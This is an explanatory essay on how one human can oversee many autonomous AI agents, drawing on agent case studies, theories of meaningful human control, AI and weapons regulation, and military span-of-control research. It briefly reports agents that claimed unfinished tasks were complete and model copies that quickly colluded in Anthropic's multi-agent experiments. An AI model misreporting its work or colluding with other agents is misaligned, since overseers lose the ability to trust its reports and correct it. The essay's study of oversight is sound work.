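# How one human can oversee many autonomous AI agents

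## AI agents in large numbers and the person in charge of them

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and businesses have begun to use them in customer service, sales and finance. One person can start dozens of agents in a morning and leave them running for hours. That person, the overseer, is responsible for all of them and can direct or stop any of them, but has time to look at only a small part of what they do.

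Human oversight of AI agents means staying in charge of them even when there are many. The overseer has to choose what to look at, what to allow in advance, and when an agent must stop and ask.

### What an agent is and how it works

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that people now use the word for systems that only call a tool, systems that independently pursue an objective over many steps, and systems that adapt their behavior over time. In their definitions, OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Users can be confused too. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood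 when a human needed to take over.

An AI agent consists of a language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces more text, and a harness, which is software that runs the model and treats some of its output as commands. If the model produces a request to open a file, for example, the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The next output might be a request to change a line in the file, and the one after that a request to run a test. Each request that the harness carries out is one action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome, and uses it to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a scripted workflow.

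Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds two more parts, the tools and the environment, and illustrates all four with an expense claim. A user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the expense. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause to ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again. A person can control the agent through any of the four parts. For example, an instruction in the harness can require the agent to flag every expense over $100. If the agent has no access to the expense software, it can read a receipt but cannot file it.

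An external action changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as by making a payment, sending a message or editing a live database. Filing the claim is an external action, but transcribing the photo is not. Most of the danger in an agent's work comes from its external actions, because a bad draft harms nobody until it leaves the workspace.

### How one person comes to have many agents

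The simplest way to run many agents is to open many sessions side by side. In early 2026 the Anthropic researcher Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents work on one shared codebase to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. A short script restarted each agent whenever it finished, and each agent claimed a piece of work by placing a text file in a shared folder so that no other agent would take it. No agent led the others. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, and the resulting compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system.

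Carlini put most of his effort into the tests that the agents ran to check their changes, and did not steer the individual steps. He had to step in when the agents moved from hundreds of small jobs to a single large one, Linux itself. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them moving again by having an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

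The other way is to have a lead agent start other agents, divide the work among them and collect their results, while the person talks mainly to the lead agent. This saves the person much of the coordination but also hides some of the work from them. Anthropic acknowledges that when an agent hands work to subagents, the user no longer has a single thread of actions to follow, and says it is still exploring how users should understand and steer such work.

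### One person's working day

Oskar Groth is the only person at Cindori, a company that makes Mac apps. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (October 2026), he describes how he moved from side-by-side sessions to lead agents. At first he kept several sessions open at once: one for a bug, one for a new feature, one for the website, and one for marketing. The agents could not see each other, so he was the only link between them. He read a bug report in the customer-support session and pasted it into a coding session. He also tried to remember which agent was working on which part of the code.

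At the end of August, Groth began giving each project a lead agent that builds nothing itself. He now has one for each area of the business, including customer support, marketing and his two main apps, Backdrop and Sensei. Each lead agent assigns a desired result, such as a fixed bug, to another agent, which works in its own copy of the code. A fresh agent reviews the change before it goes into the main version. One more lead agent oversees the area leads. It routes new work, follows up on stalled work and sends Groth a digest each morning of what needs his attention.

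Groth's remaining work is mostly to pass ideas to the lead agents, answer their questions, and decide matters of taste, direction and money. During the first month, when he used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, he still often went into individual sessions because the coordination was not good enough. After he switched to Anthropic's Claude Code with a newer model, he found that the lead agents followed up on work and brought him the issues that needed his attention.

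From January to early September 2026, Backdrop's main version received 363 commits, or saved changes. In two weeks from the end of September it received 2,028, more than in the previous five years. These counts somewhat overstate the gain, because Groth used to work for a day or more before saving a change, and they don't measure quality. The number of pull requests, or proposed bundles of changes, matters more for oversight. Sensei's main version absorbed 662 of them in five days. If Groth had spent eight hours a day doing nothing but reading them, he would have had under four minutes for each. He can't have been checking that code in any detail while also running the rest of the company, and he calls himself the bottleneck.

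### Three positions for the human

A person can oversee an agent in three ways. The person can approve each action before the agent takes it. The person can watch the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong. Or the person can set terms beforehand (the goal, the permitted tools, a spending limit) and review the results afterwards. Engineers and military writers often say that a person who approves each action is "in the loop" and a person who watches is "on the loop".

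The attention needed for deciding grows with the number of actions, and the attention needed for watching grows with the number of agents. Setting terms takes attention mainly when the person writes the terms and when the results come in, so people with many agents tend to move towards it, as Groth did. The drawback is that by the time a reviewer discovers a wrong payment, the money has gone.

Even people with few agents move away from deciding each action. Claude Code asks the user to approve every action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent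 for newcomers, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving actions to monitoring the agent.

That may be right, but an interruption shows only that somebody noticed something. Anthropic cannot tell how closely anyone watched the other 91 percent of turns. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, so the figures mostly describe people close to their work. They are weak evidence about anyone who leaves 50 agents alone for an afternoon.

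A user can give an agent more freedom for some actions than for others. In Anthropic's products, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, blocked, or in need of approval, and so might let an agent read a calendar freely but insist on approving every invitation it sends. Claude Code also has a planning mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent begins and can still interrupt later. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) presents a framework of five levels, defined by the user's role, and its running example keeps the same model, tools and request at all five. How much a person decides therefore depends partly on the choices of whoever builds or configures the agent, and not only on how capable the model is.

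### Why armies, and where the comparison breaks

Operators of power stations and pipelines have supervised many automatic controllers at once for decades. Unlike a controller that holds a pressure steady, an AI agent has to work out what its operator meant, as a soldier does with a commander's orders. A military commander directs many subordinates who use their own judgment in places the commander cannot see, and relies on reports that arrive late and incomplete. Armies responded by limiting how many subordinates report directly to one superior, stating the purpose of an operation so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails, specifying what each rank may decide without asking, and setting what subordinates must report.

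AI researchers have started to borrow from research on human organizations. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind use it to design ways of handing tasks to agents. They consider it crucial to find out how many agents one expert can supervise before tiredness sets in or mistakes become too frequent. They give no number and expect it to vary with the task and with how much reliability is worth paying for.

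Methods borrowed from the military may not work for agents. Soldiers in a platoon have different histories, so one may notice that another has misread an order, whereas fifty agents may all be copies of one model. The Chinese technology reporter 一水 (2026), in *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了*, reports that in Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, copies of the same model were so alike that they could err together and quickly collude. Adding copies therefore adds less independent judgment than adding people would.

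Speed is another difference. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents can work for longer than people and take in large bodies of information at once, whereas existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough. A commander often has some time between a bad decision and its consequences, but an overseer of agents may have only seconds. Agents can also be bad at judging time. Carlini found that his agents could not tell how long they had been working and would spend hours running tests if left alone, so he added a fast option that ran only a small sample of them.

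Soldiers answer to military law if they disobey, can hope for promotion if they do well, and come to know their commander over months of service. None of this applies to an agent. Each of Carlini's agents began every session with no memory of the last, apart from the notes it found in the files. An overseer has to rely instead on the model's training, the permissions and the checks on the work. The overseer does have one advantage over a commander, because software can make a forbidden action impossible, while an army can usually only forbid it.

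### An invented example

In this invented example, one engineer spends an 8-hour shift overseeing 50 agents that maintain an online retailer's order and payment software. Each agent takes 200 actions an hour, so the group takes 80,000 actions during the shift. Most of these actions, such as reading code, editing a private copy or running a test, affect only the agents' workspaces. Two percent, or 1,600, are external actions, such as issuing a refund, emailing a customer or altering the live order database. Eight of these would do harm. One might refund the same order twice, and another might delete addresses for parcels that have not yet shipped. The engineer does not know in advance which eight they are.

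Fifty agents is a plausible load for one person in late 2026. *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First* (Jozefiak, 2026) describes days with 50 or more agent threads open. The 2 percent is an assumption, but it has some indirect support. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' traffic were irreversible, and external actions are a broader class because an engineer can undo some of them. No similar measurement supports the figure of 8 harmful actions.

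## What makes oversight meaningful

The engineer at the online retailer is formally in charge of 50 agents, but may not actually oversee them. Laws and military policies call for "effective" human oversight or "meaningful" human control, and philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to work out what a person must know and be able to do to meet those standards.

### Oversight and three related ideas

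*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's behavior or its effects. The overseer might step in while the system is running, reverse a bad decision afterwards, or adjust its settings to improve later results.

Sterz and colleagues take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk. Supervision can also serve other ends. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervision of automated machines into five jobs: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to AI agents. A manager could do all five jobs just to get more work out of the agents.

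Control is the power to make a system behave one way rather than another. Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, and it can fall on a person who had neither control nor knowledge. The retailer can make the engineer accountable for 80,000 actions by adding a sentence to a job description. (Legal responsibility for what agents do is a separate question, tied to the authority that people delegate to them.)

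### What the overseer needs

Starting from the aim of reducing risk, Sterz and colleagues ask what a person needs in order to do so reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

1. The overseer has causal power, which means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option".
2. The overseer has epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
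3. The overseer has self-control, which means being able to choose a course of action and follow through. Someone whose mind wanders during the dull job of watching a fleet of self-driving cars has lost it.
4. The overseer has fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the other three and use them to do harm.

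A person is effective at oversight if and only if all four conditions hold. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify that amount, so they give no maximum number of agents that one person can oversee.

On this account, moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an engineer who could not have known about a bad refund is not morally responsible for missing it, whatever the job description says. People seem to feel this too. In an experiment in *Don't blame me*, a 2026 paper on moral responsibility in human oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This result concerns how overseers feel and doesn't show how well they perform.

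The conditions can also undermine one another. If a system is reliable, it is rational for the overseer to pay it less attention, which reduces their epistemic access. If the chance to override lasts only a split second, the overseer loses causal power as well. Accountability can also backfire, because an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output through.

### What the whole arrangement needs

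Sterz and colleagues set conditions for a person, while *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets conditions for the machine and the people around it. The paper addresses the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many parties had endorsed "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. The theory requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone acting under a powerful drug still causes their movements, but good reasons to stop would have no effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

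The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is counterfactual, and they adapt it from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge: had the reasons or the facts been different, the system would have behaved differently in the right way. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies very well until someone noticed that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photos. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. For a refund agent, tracking means that two statements are true:

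- If the retailer had already refunded the order, the agent would not refund it again.
- If the retailer had not refunded the order and the customer were entitled to the money, the agent would pay.

An agent that has never met a duplicate claim may have a perfect record and still fail the test.

The condition called tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

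To satisfy tracing, one person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then nobody satisfies tracing. A company that buys agents can easily end up in the same position if only the developer knows how the model fails and only the manager knows who will be blamed.

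Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is guilty because of that control.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues apply this second account to AI agents. They argue that intervening on every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern may come too late to prevent harm. They therefore propose adding "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, the person writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the work, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand back control. Afterwards the person compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next round.

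Their running example is an agent that handles the correspondence of the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict or a minor topic. But students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them. The head cares about mentoring and would have objected if she had seen the pattern. Someone approving the refusals one at a time could easily have missed it.

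An arrangement like this can fail because the agenda omits something, the software can't turn the agenda into a form the agent can follow, the agent doesn't comply, or nobody reads the records. Baum and colleagues also concede that agendas and review schedules can become a formality that satisfies a regulator and changes nothing. They say their framework makes this illusion of control identifiable but can't prevent it, which is a modest benefit because someone still has to check for it.

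They cite tests of deployed agents in which some agents reported a task as complete when it wasn't, and conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and current systems can't support it, companies should hold off deploying them. Their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and leaves out the effects of agents interacting with one another. Groth's lead agents, which pass work among themselves, probably fall at least partly outside it.

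### What the official texts require

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the directive with British and NATO policies, which use similarly open-ended phrases, such as "appropriate human oversight".

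The word "appropriate" leaves the level to whoever applies the directive, and the sentence sets no limit on how many weapons one person may direct. The sentence is also a requirement on design, so a weapon can meet it by allowing judgment that nobody exercises. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it covers neither the retailer's agents nor a military agent that breaks into computer networks. It is less clear whether the directive covers software that chooses targets for other weapons. The think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that such software should count as a weapon system in its own right.

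The directive dates from 2012 and, as of March 2026, was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft law that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The duty would then cover how personnel act rather than how systems are designed, although "appropriate" would remain as vague as before.

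Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues quote it, the article requires providers to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

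- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well but has almost nothing on fitting intentions. A separate article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision specifies how many systems one person may oversee, or how well they must understand them for oversight to be effective. Sterz and colleagues expected technical standards and courts to fill in the details. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk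 systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated 2026).

The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The delay covers Article 14, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human-oversight obligations themselves are unchanged. The regulation did weaken a related duty that affects epistemic access. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes as a whole "more cosmetic than real".

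### Green's objection

A requirement for oversight might do harm if nobody can meet it, as Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) after analyzing 41 policy documents from around the world. As Sterz and colleagues present his case, there is little evidence that people can reliably improve on an algorithm's decisions by overseeing it. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. Agencies often buy an algorithm because they expect it to outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

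Requiring human oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person overseeing it instead of defending the algorithm on its merits. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before anyone relies on them to do so.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since human operators have sometimes caught a machine's errors, and that people should agree on what oversight is before giving up on it. That seems fair for a single algorithm that produces one recommendation at a time. But the retailer's engineer faces 80,000 actions a shift, so the reply offers little reassurance there, and Green's demand for evidence is hard to reject.

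### Three overseers

Suppose three engineers take turns at the retailer.

The first engineer approves every request without reading it, perhaps because of approval fatigue, the loss of care that comes with too many requests. In the log, this engineer looks like the most diligent of the three. The engineer has causal power, because rejecting a request would stop the action. But they would approve a duplicate refund just as they would a first one, so their approval doesn't help the system track the facts. They lack epistemic access, and may also lack self-control or fitting intentions.

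The second engineer can halt all 50 agents at once but does not understand what they are doing. With causal power but no epistemic access, the engineer can only stop agents at random or wait until the damage shows. Waiting may be good enough when damage shows quickly and the engineer can undo it, as with some refunds, but not when an agent has deleted the addresses for parcels about to ship. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats interruptibility, legibility and human oversight as separate principles, and this engineer has only interruptibility. A conscientious person can end up in this position. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents' opacity, adaptation and delegation erode an operator's understanding of the system and leave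 less time to intervene.

The third engineer spends an afternoon writing good limits (no refund over $100, no second refund on an order, no deletions from the live database) and then sleeps while the agents work. Under the four conditions, there is no effective oversight during the night, because a sleeping person knows nothing of the situation and can't act on it. By the standard of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, responsibility can trace back to the engineer's work that afternoon, and the agents may track the engineer's reasons wherever the limits hold. But if an agent emails one customer's address to another, which the limits don't mention, tracking may well fail. Baum and colleagues would also require that something be able to call a human during the night and that the engineer read the record in the morning. The engineer can fairly claim to be overseeing the risks that the limits cover,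 but nobody is overseeing the agents for other risks until morning.

### The argument that one person cannot do it

The case against one person overseeing many agents has two premises:

1. Oversight is meaningful only if the overseer attends to each consequential decision.
2. A large group of agents makes thousands of consequential decisions, and one person cannot attend to thousands.

Conclusion: one person cannot meaningfully oversee a large group of agents.

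The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise looks solid. In an 8-hour shift of 28,800 seconds with no breaks, the retailer's engineer has about a third of a second for each action, or 18 seconds for each of the 1,600 external ones. Only eight of the actions do harm, but the engineer can't tell which, so they must either look at every action that might be harmful or trust something else to pick out the harmful ones.

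Peter Asaro and others defend the first premise. They hold that an autonomous weapon is under meaningful human control only if a human decides on each attack close to the time it happens. This view is attractive because a rule written in advance can't take account of facts that emerge later, and people may be better than machines at judging unusual cases.

But the premise is too strong as a general claim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that control does not require closeness in time or space. They point to airliners with collision-avoidance systems, where the default policy in a split-second emergency is to defer to the system. The pilot's responsibility begins earlier, with checking that the system will let the pilot do what a pilot ought to do. An essay in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about conventional weapons, which already lack continuous human oversight after launch.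 It argues that people exercise judgment beforehand, when they decide to authorize force.

The premise would also mean that no hospital director oversees a hospital. A defender could accept this, or could answer that a hospital has other people to attend to the individual decisions, whereas fifty copies of one model are not other people in the relevant sense. The second answer has some force.

Paying attention to each decision would not be enough either. The students who couldn't get a meeting were harmed by a pattern of refusals, which a person could have missed even after looking carefully at each one.

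### What a reply has to show

A natural reply is that a person can oversee classes of decision rather than each decision separately. The engineer decides once that agents may refund up to $100 without asking, and that decision covers hundreds of refunds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this in principle, but deny that following the official procedure is enough. A commander who approves a weapon's use without understanding the weapon does not gain control by filling in the form. Anyone who claims to oversee a particular group of agents this way has several things to show.

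The members of a class must be alike in every respect that would change the overseer's decision. The $100 rule alone would let through a duplicate refund of $40 just as it would a legitimate one. To test whether the agents tell the two apart, the engineer could add some duplicate claims to the queue. A clean record doesn't show that they do, for the same reason that good scores didn't show that the classifier could recognize a wolf.

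Class boundaries must be enforced even when no one is watching. If a case fits no class, the agent must recognize this, or another mechanism must stop the action. The case must then wait for a human rather than be assigned to the nearest class that would permit the action.

The engineer has to discover a bad rule while the damage is still small. When actions are reversible, the engineer can learn from the first few mistakes. But a later review can't undo the harm from an irreversible action, so the engineer has to get the rule right from the start or judge those cases individually. The engineer also needs records that don't depend solely on the agents' own reports, because agents have reported unfinished work as finished.

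Finally, the classes have to be few enough for the engineer to think about each one. If the 1,600 external actions fall into 30 classes, the engineer could spend 16 minutes of a shift on each class. With 1,000 classes, the engineer has less than half a minute for each, and the original argument applies again.

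## Span of control: how many subordinates one person can direct

If 50 agents are too many for one engineer to follow, how many would be manageable? Armies and management theorists have long argued about the same question for human subordinates. Their term "span of control" means the number of subordinates who report directly to one superior, so a general with 15,000 soldiers may have a span of only five.

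### Three to six brains

The limit was once partly physical. *More Tooth, Less Skull* (Hoover, 2012), a study of how the U.S. Army should organize its battalions, recounts that a commander could direct only as many units as he could see or as could hear his orders. Napoleon thought that nobody could command more than five separate forces in one theater of war. Clausewitz worried that orders would lose speed and exactness in an army of more than ten parts.

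In *The Soul and Body of an Army* (1921), the British general Ian Hamilton wrote that an ordinary person works best when directing "from three to six other brains". He based this on how often subordinates need to consult their chief. Two experienced heads of branches will seldom need to consult a chief who delegates properly, so he won't have enough to do. Three will keep him fairly busy, and six will give most bosses a ten-hour day. Hamilton warned of a politician who took over Munitions, gave seventeen subchiefs direct access to himself, and nearly died of overwork while holding up everyone else's work.

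Hamilton added that one person can direct more subordinates when each has less responsibility. He therefore wanted groups of about three near the top of an organization and about six near the bottom.

The management theorist V. A. Graicunas quoted this passage in a 1933 paper, in which he tried to give the limit a theoretical basis. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted the paper. Lyndall Urwick, who worked closely with Graicunas, later resisted the pressure in business for wider spans. According to Hoover, Urwick granted that a wide span pushes authority and ingenuity downward, but wanted companies to weigh that against the confusion and indecision that come with too many subordinates.

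### Graicunas's count

Graicunas began with what psychologists called the span of attention: most people who hear a row of digits can repeat no more than six. He then argued that a supervisor has to keep track of relationships as well as individuals. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom has a relationship with each of them alone, which makes two. He also deals with them as a pair, which Graicunas counted as two more because Dick behaves differently when Harry is there, and Harry when Dick is there. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick also affect any work they do together in Tom's absence, which brings the total to six relationships for two subordinates.

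The same count works for any number of subordinates, n:

- There are n direct relationships, one with each person.
- Each of the n people has a view of the other n − 1, which gives n(n − 1) cross relationships.
- For group relationships, take one subordinate and count the groups that could include that person. Each of the other n − 1 people is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, minus the one that leaves the person alone. Repeating this for everyone gives n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1).

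The sum is n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1).

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |

Adding a fifth subordinate raises the number of relationships from 44 to 100, or 127 percent, while working capacity grows by 25 percent (Graicunas wrote 20, apparently by mistake). He concluded that a superior should have at most five direct subordinates, and most probably only four. For 50 subordinates, his formula gives about 28 quadrillion relationships.

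The formula's 28 quadrillion relationships are those that could occur. Most never will, because no manager meets separately with every possible subset of the staff. The formula also doesn't account for the time each relationship takes, so a feud between two deputies counts the same as a pair who never meet. Graicunas admitted that he had no way to weight the different kinds of relationship, so he chose the most inclusive count. His alternative count gives 283 relationships for eight subordinates instead of 1,080.

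Graicunas also assumed the limit of four or five subordinates rather than deriving it from his formula. He assumed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers the formula gives for four subordinates.

Graicunas's more lasting point is that the connections among subordinates can take more of a supervisor's attention than the subordinates themselves. He therefore made an exception for routine work and for people whose work is unconnected. The general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

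### The rule of five in practice

American emergency services use a similar number. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches a standard way to organize the people who respond to a fire or a flood. FEMA's *ICS Principle* gives three to seven people as an effective span. Fewer is generally inefficient, and more is generally too many for one supervisor. FEMA's *NIMS Management* sets the optimum at five but calls it a guideline, and adds that good incident management frequently needs a very different ratio. An older lesson, *Command and Management Under NIMS*, allows exceptions for lower-risk assignments and for crews that work close together. FEMA cites experience, not experiments, as the basis for the range.

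A 2003 U.S. Army field manual, which Hoover cites, similarly states that commanders can effectively command two to five subordinates. In peacetime, a battalion commander has three to five maneuver companies, the ones that move and fight. The Army's infantry divisions in the Second World War had three regiments each.

Commanders with these spans have help. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its doctrine on command and control, states that "commanders cannot exercise command and control alone". In a division or larger formation, a deputy extends the commander's span of control, and trained staff officers take over routine decisions. The retailer's engineer has no deputy or staff, unless software does their work, so the military figure is, if anything, too high for someone working alone.

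### The pentomic division

The U.S. Army once deliberately widened its spans of control. From 1957 to 1963, infantry and airborne divisions had five "battle groups" instead of three regiments, as Army Times' *Should the Army bring back the Pentomic division* (2025) recounts. Planners expected the next war to be nuclear, so they wanted units that could scatter and fight on their own, each small enough that the division could survive losing it. They also removed the battalion, the level of command between the regiment and the company, so the colonel commanding a battle group directed its companies himself.

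The colonel formally commanded five rifle companies, a mortar battery, and a headquarters and support company, but the Army usually attached armor, artillery, engineers and air defense as well. Colonel David Hackworth recalled that a commander "could easily find himself with at least nine maneuver elements", which he thought was well beyond the ability of most colonels of the day.

In the early 1960s, the Army went back to a division of three brigades, each meant to control two to five battalions. *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century*, a history of these designs, partly blames the missing level of command and inadequate communications equipment, which together caused serious problems for commanders at every level. But it also gives reasons that have nothing to do with span:

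- The battle groups could not sustain a long fight, and the division had only enough armored carriers to move one of them at a time.
- Army leaders badly misjudged what nuclear weapons would do to a battlefield.
- The same division had to be ready for nuclear and conventional war, which called for opposite designs.
- The Chief of Staff, Maxwell Taylor, pushed the design through after incomplete testing, at a time when the Army was losing budget and prestige to the Air Force.

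No pentomic division ever fought a war, and the design had many faults besides its wide span of control, so its failure is weak evidence that five subordinates are too many. It is better evidence that removing a level of command overloads the people above it when their means of communication don't improve to match. Giving one engineer ten more agents and the same dashboard risks the same overload.

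### What officers and organizations report

*Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon* (Ford, Mullen and Christ, 1998), an Army Research Institute study, reports interviews with 55 officers about missions they had taken part in. For combat missions, the officers rated how seven factors affected the difficulty of command, from −3 (much harder) to +3 (much easier). Unit continuity, which covers shared experience and settled procedures, scored highest, at 1.88. The skill of the people involved scored 1.68, technology 1.27, and the complexity of the environment −1.68. Organizational structure, which includes the number of units, scored only 0.83. Ford and colleagues found this the most surprising result because classical theory treats structure as the main factor.

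Five of the officers described commanding brigades, with between six and eleven subordinate units. Only one of them, who had nine, called the number a hindrance. By Graicunas's count, the commander with eleven had over 110 times as many relationships to manage as someone with five, but didn't call the number a hindrance. Commanders of supply and maintenance units were less comfortable with their spans. Two of the three who led forward support battalions, each responsible for 12 units, said the number hindered them.

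These are opinions, and 41 of the 44 combat missions were training exercises. No officer ran the same mission twice with different numbers of subordinates. Still, the interviews make it hard to believe that five is a fixed limit of the human mind, and Ford and colleagues call the reasoning behind the "rule of five" outdated. Hoover notes that some battalions in Iraq and Afghanistan took on extra maneuver companies. He wants to make that arrangement permanent but concedes that the correct ratio remains speculative.

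Research on civilian organizations also gives no universal number. Tomašev and colleagues, who take the concept from Ouchi and Dowling (1974), cite Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty (2005) for the finding that the right span depends on the goal. They cite Bohte and Meier (2001) for the finding that getting the structure right matters most when tasks are complex, and Keren and Levhari (1979) for the view that the best span depends on how much an organization values reliability over cost. The best span for the same manager and staff can therefore change with the organization's priorities. Fifty agents might be sensible if the retailer mainly wants cheap refunds, but far too many if it mainly wants to catch the eight harmful actions in a shift.

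### Simon's objection

Narrow spans also have a drawback, which Herbert Simon thought their advocates ignored. In an organization of a given size, narrower spans mean more levels. This conflicts with another principle that sounds just as sensible, that a matter should pass through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) compared the principles of management to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs, and gave this conflict as an example.

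Simon illustrated this with two imaginary proposals for a small health department. In one, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who is overwhelmed by detail, so the proposal is to appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the other, those posts already exist. Approvals are slow, too many matters are reviewed repeatedly, and some of the best-trained staff spend their time on administration, so the proposal is to abolish the posts. Each proposal is convincing on its own, and the principle of narrow spans is no help in choosing between them.

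Simon argued that in a large organization, two people in different branches who need to settle something must take it up to a common superior and wait for the answer to come back as an order. He also complained that advocates of narrow spans had proposed limits of three, five, even eleven subordinates without explaining why. This complaint is a little unfair to Graicunas, whose paper appears in a volume that Simon cites, but it mostly stands because Graicunas assumed the capacity he needed to establish.

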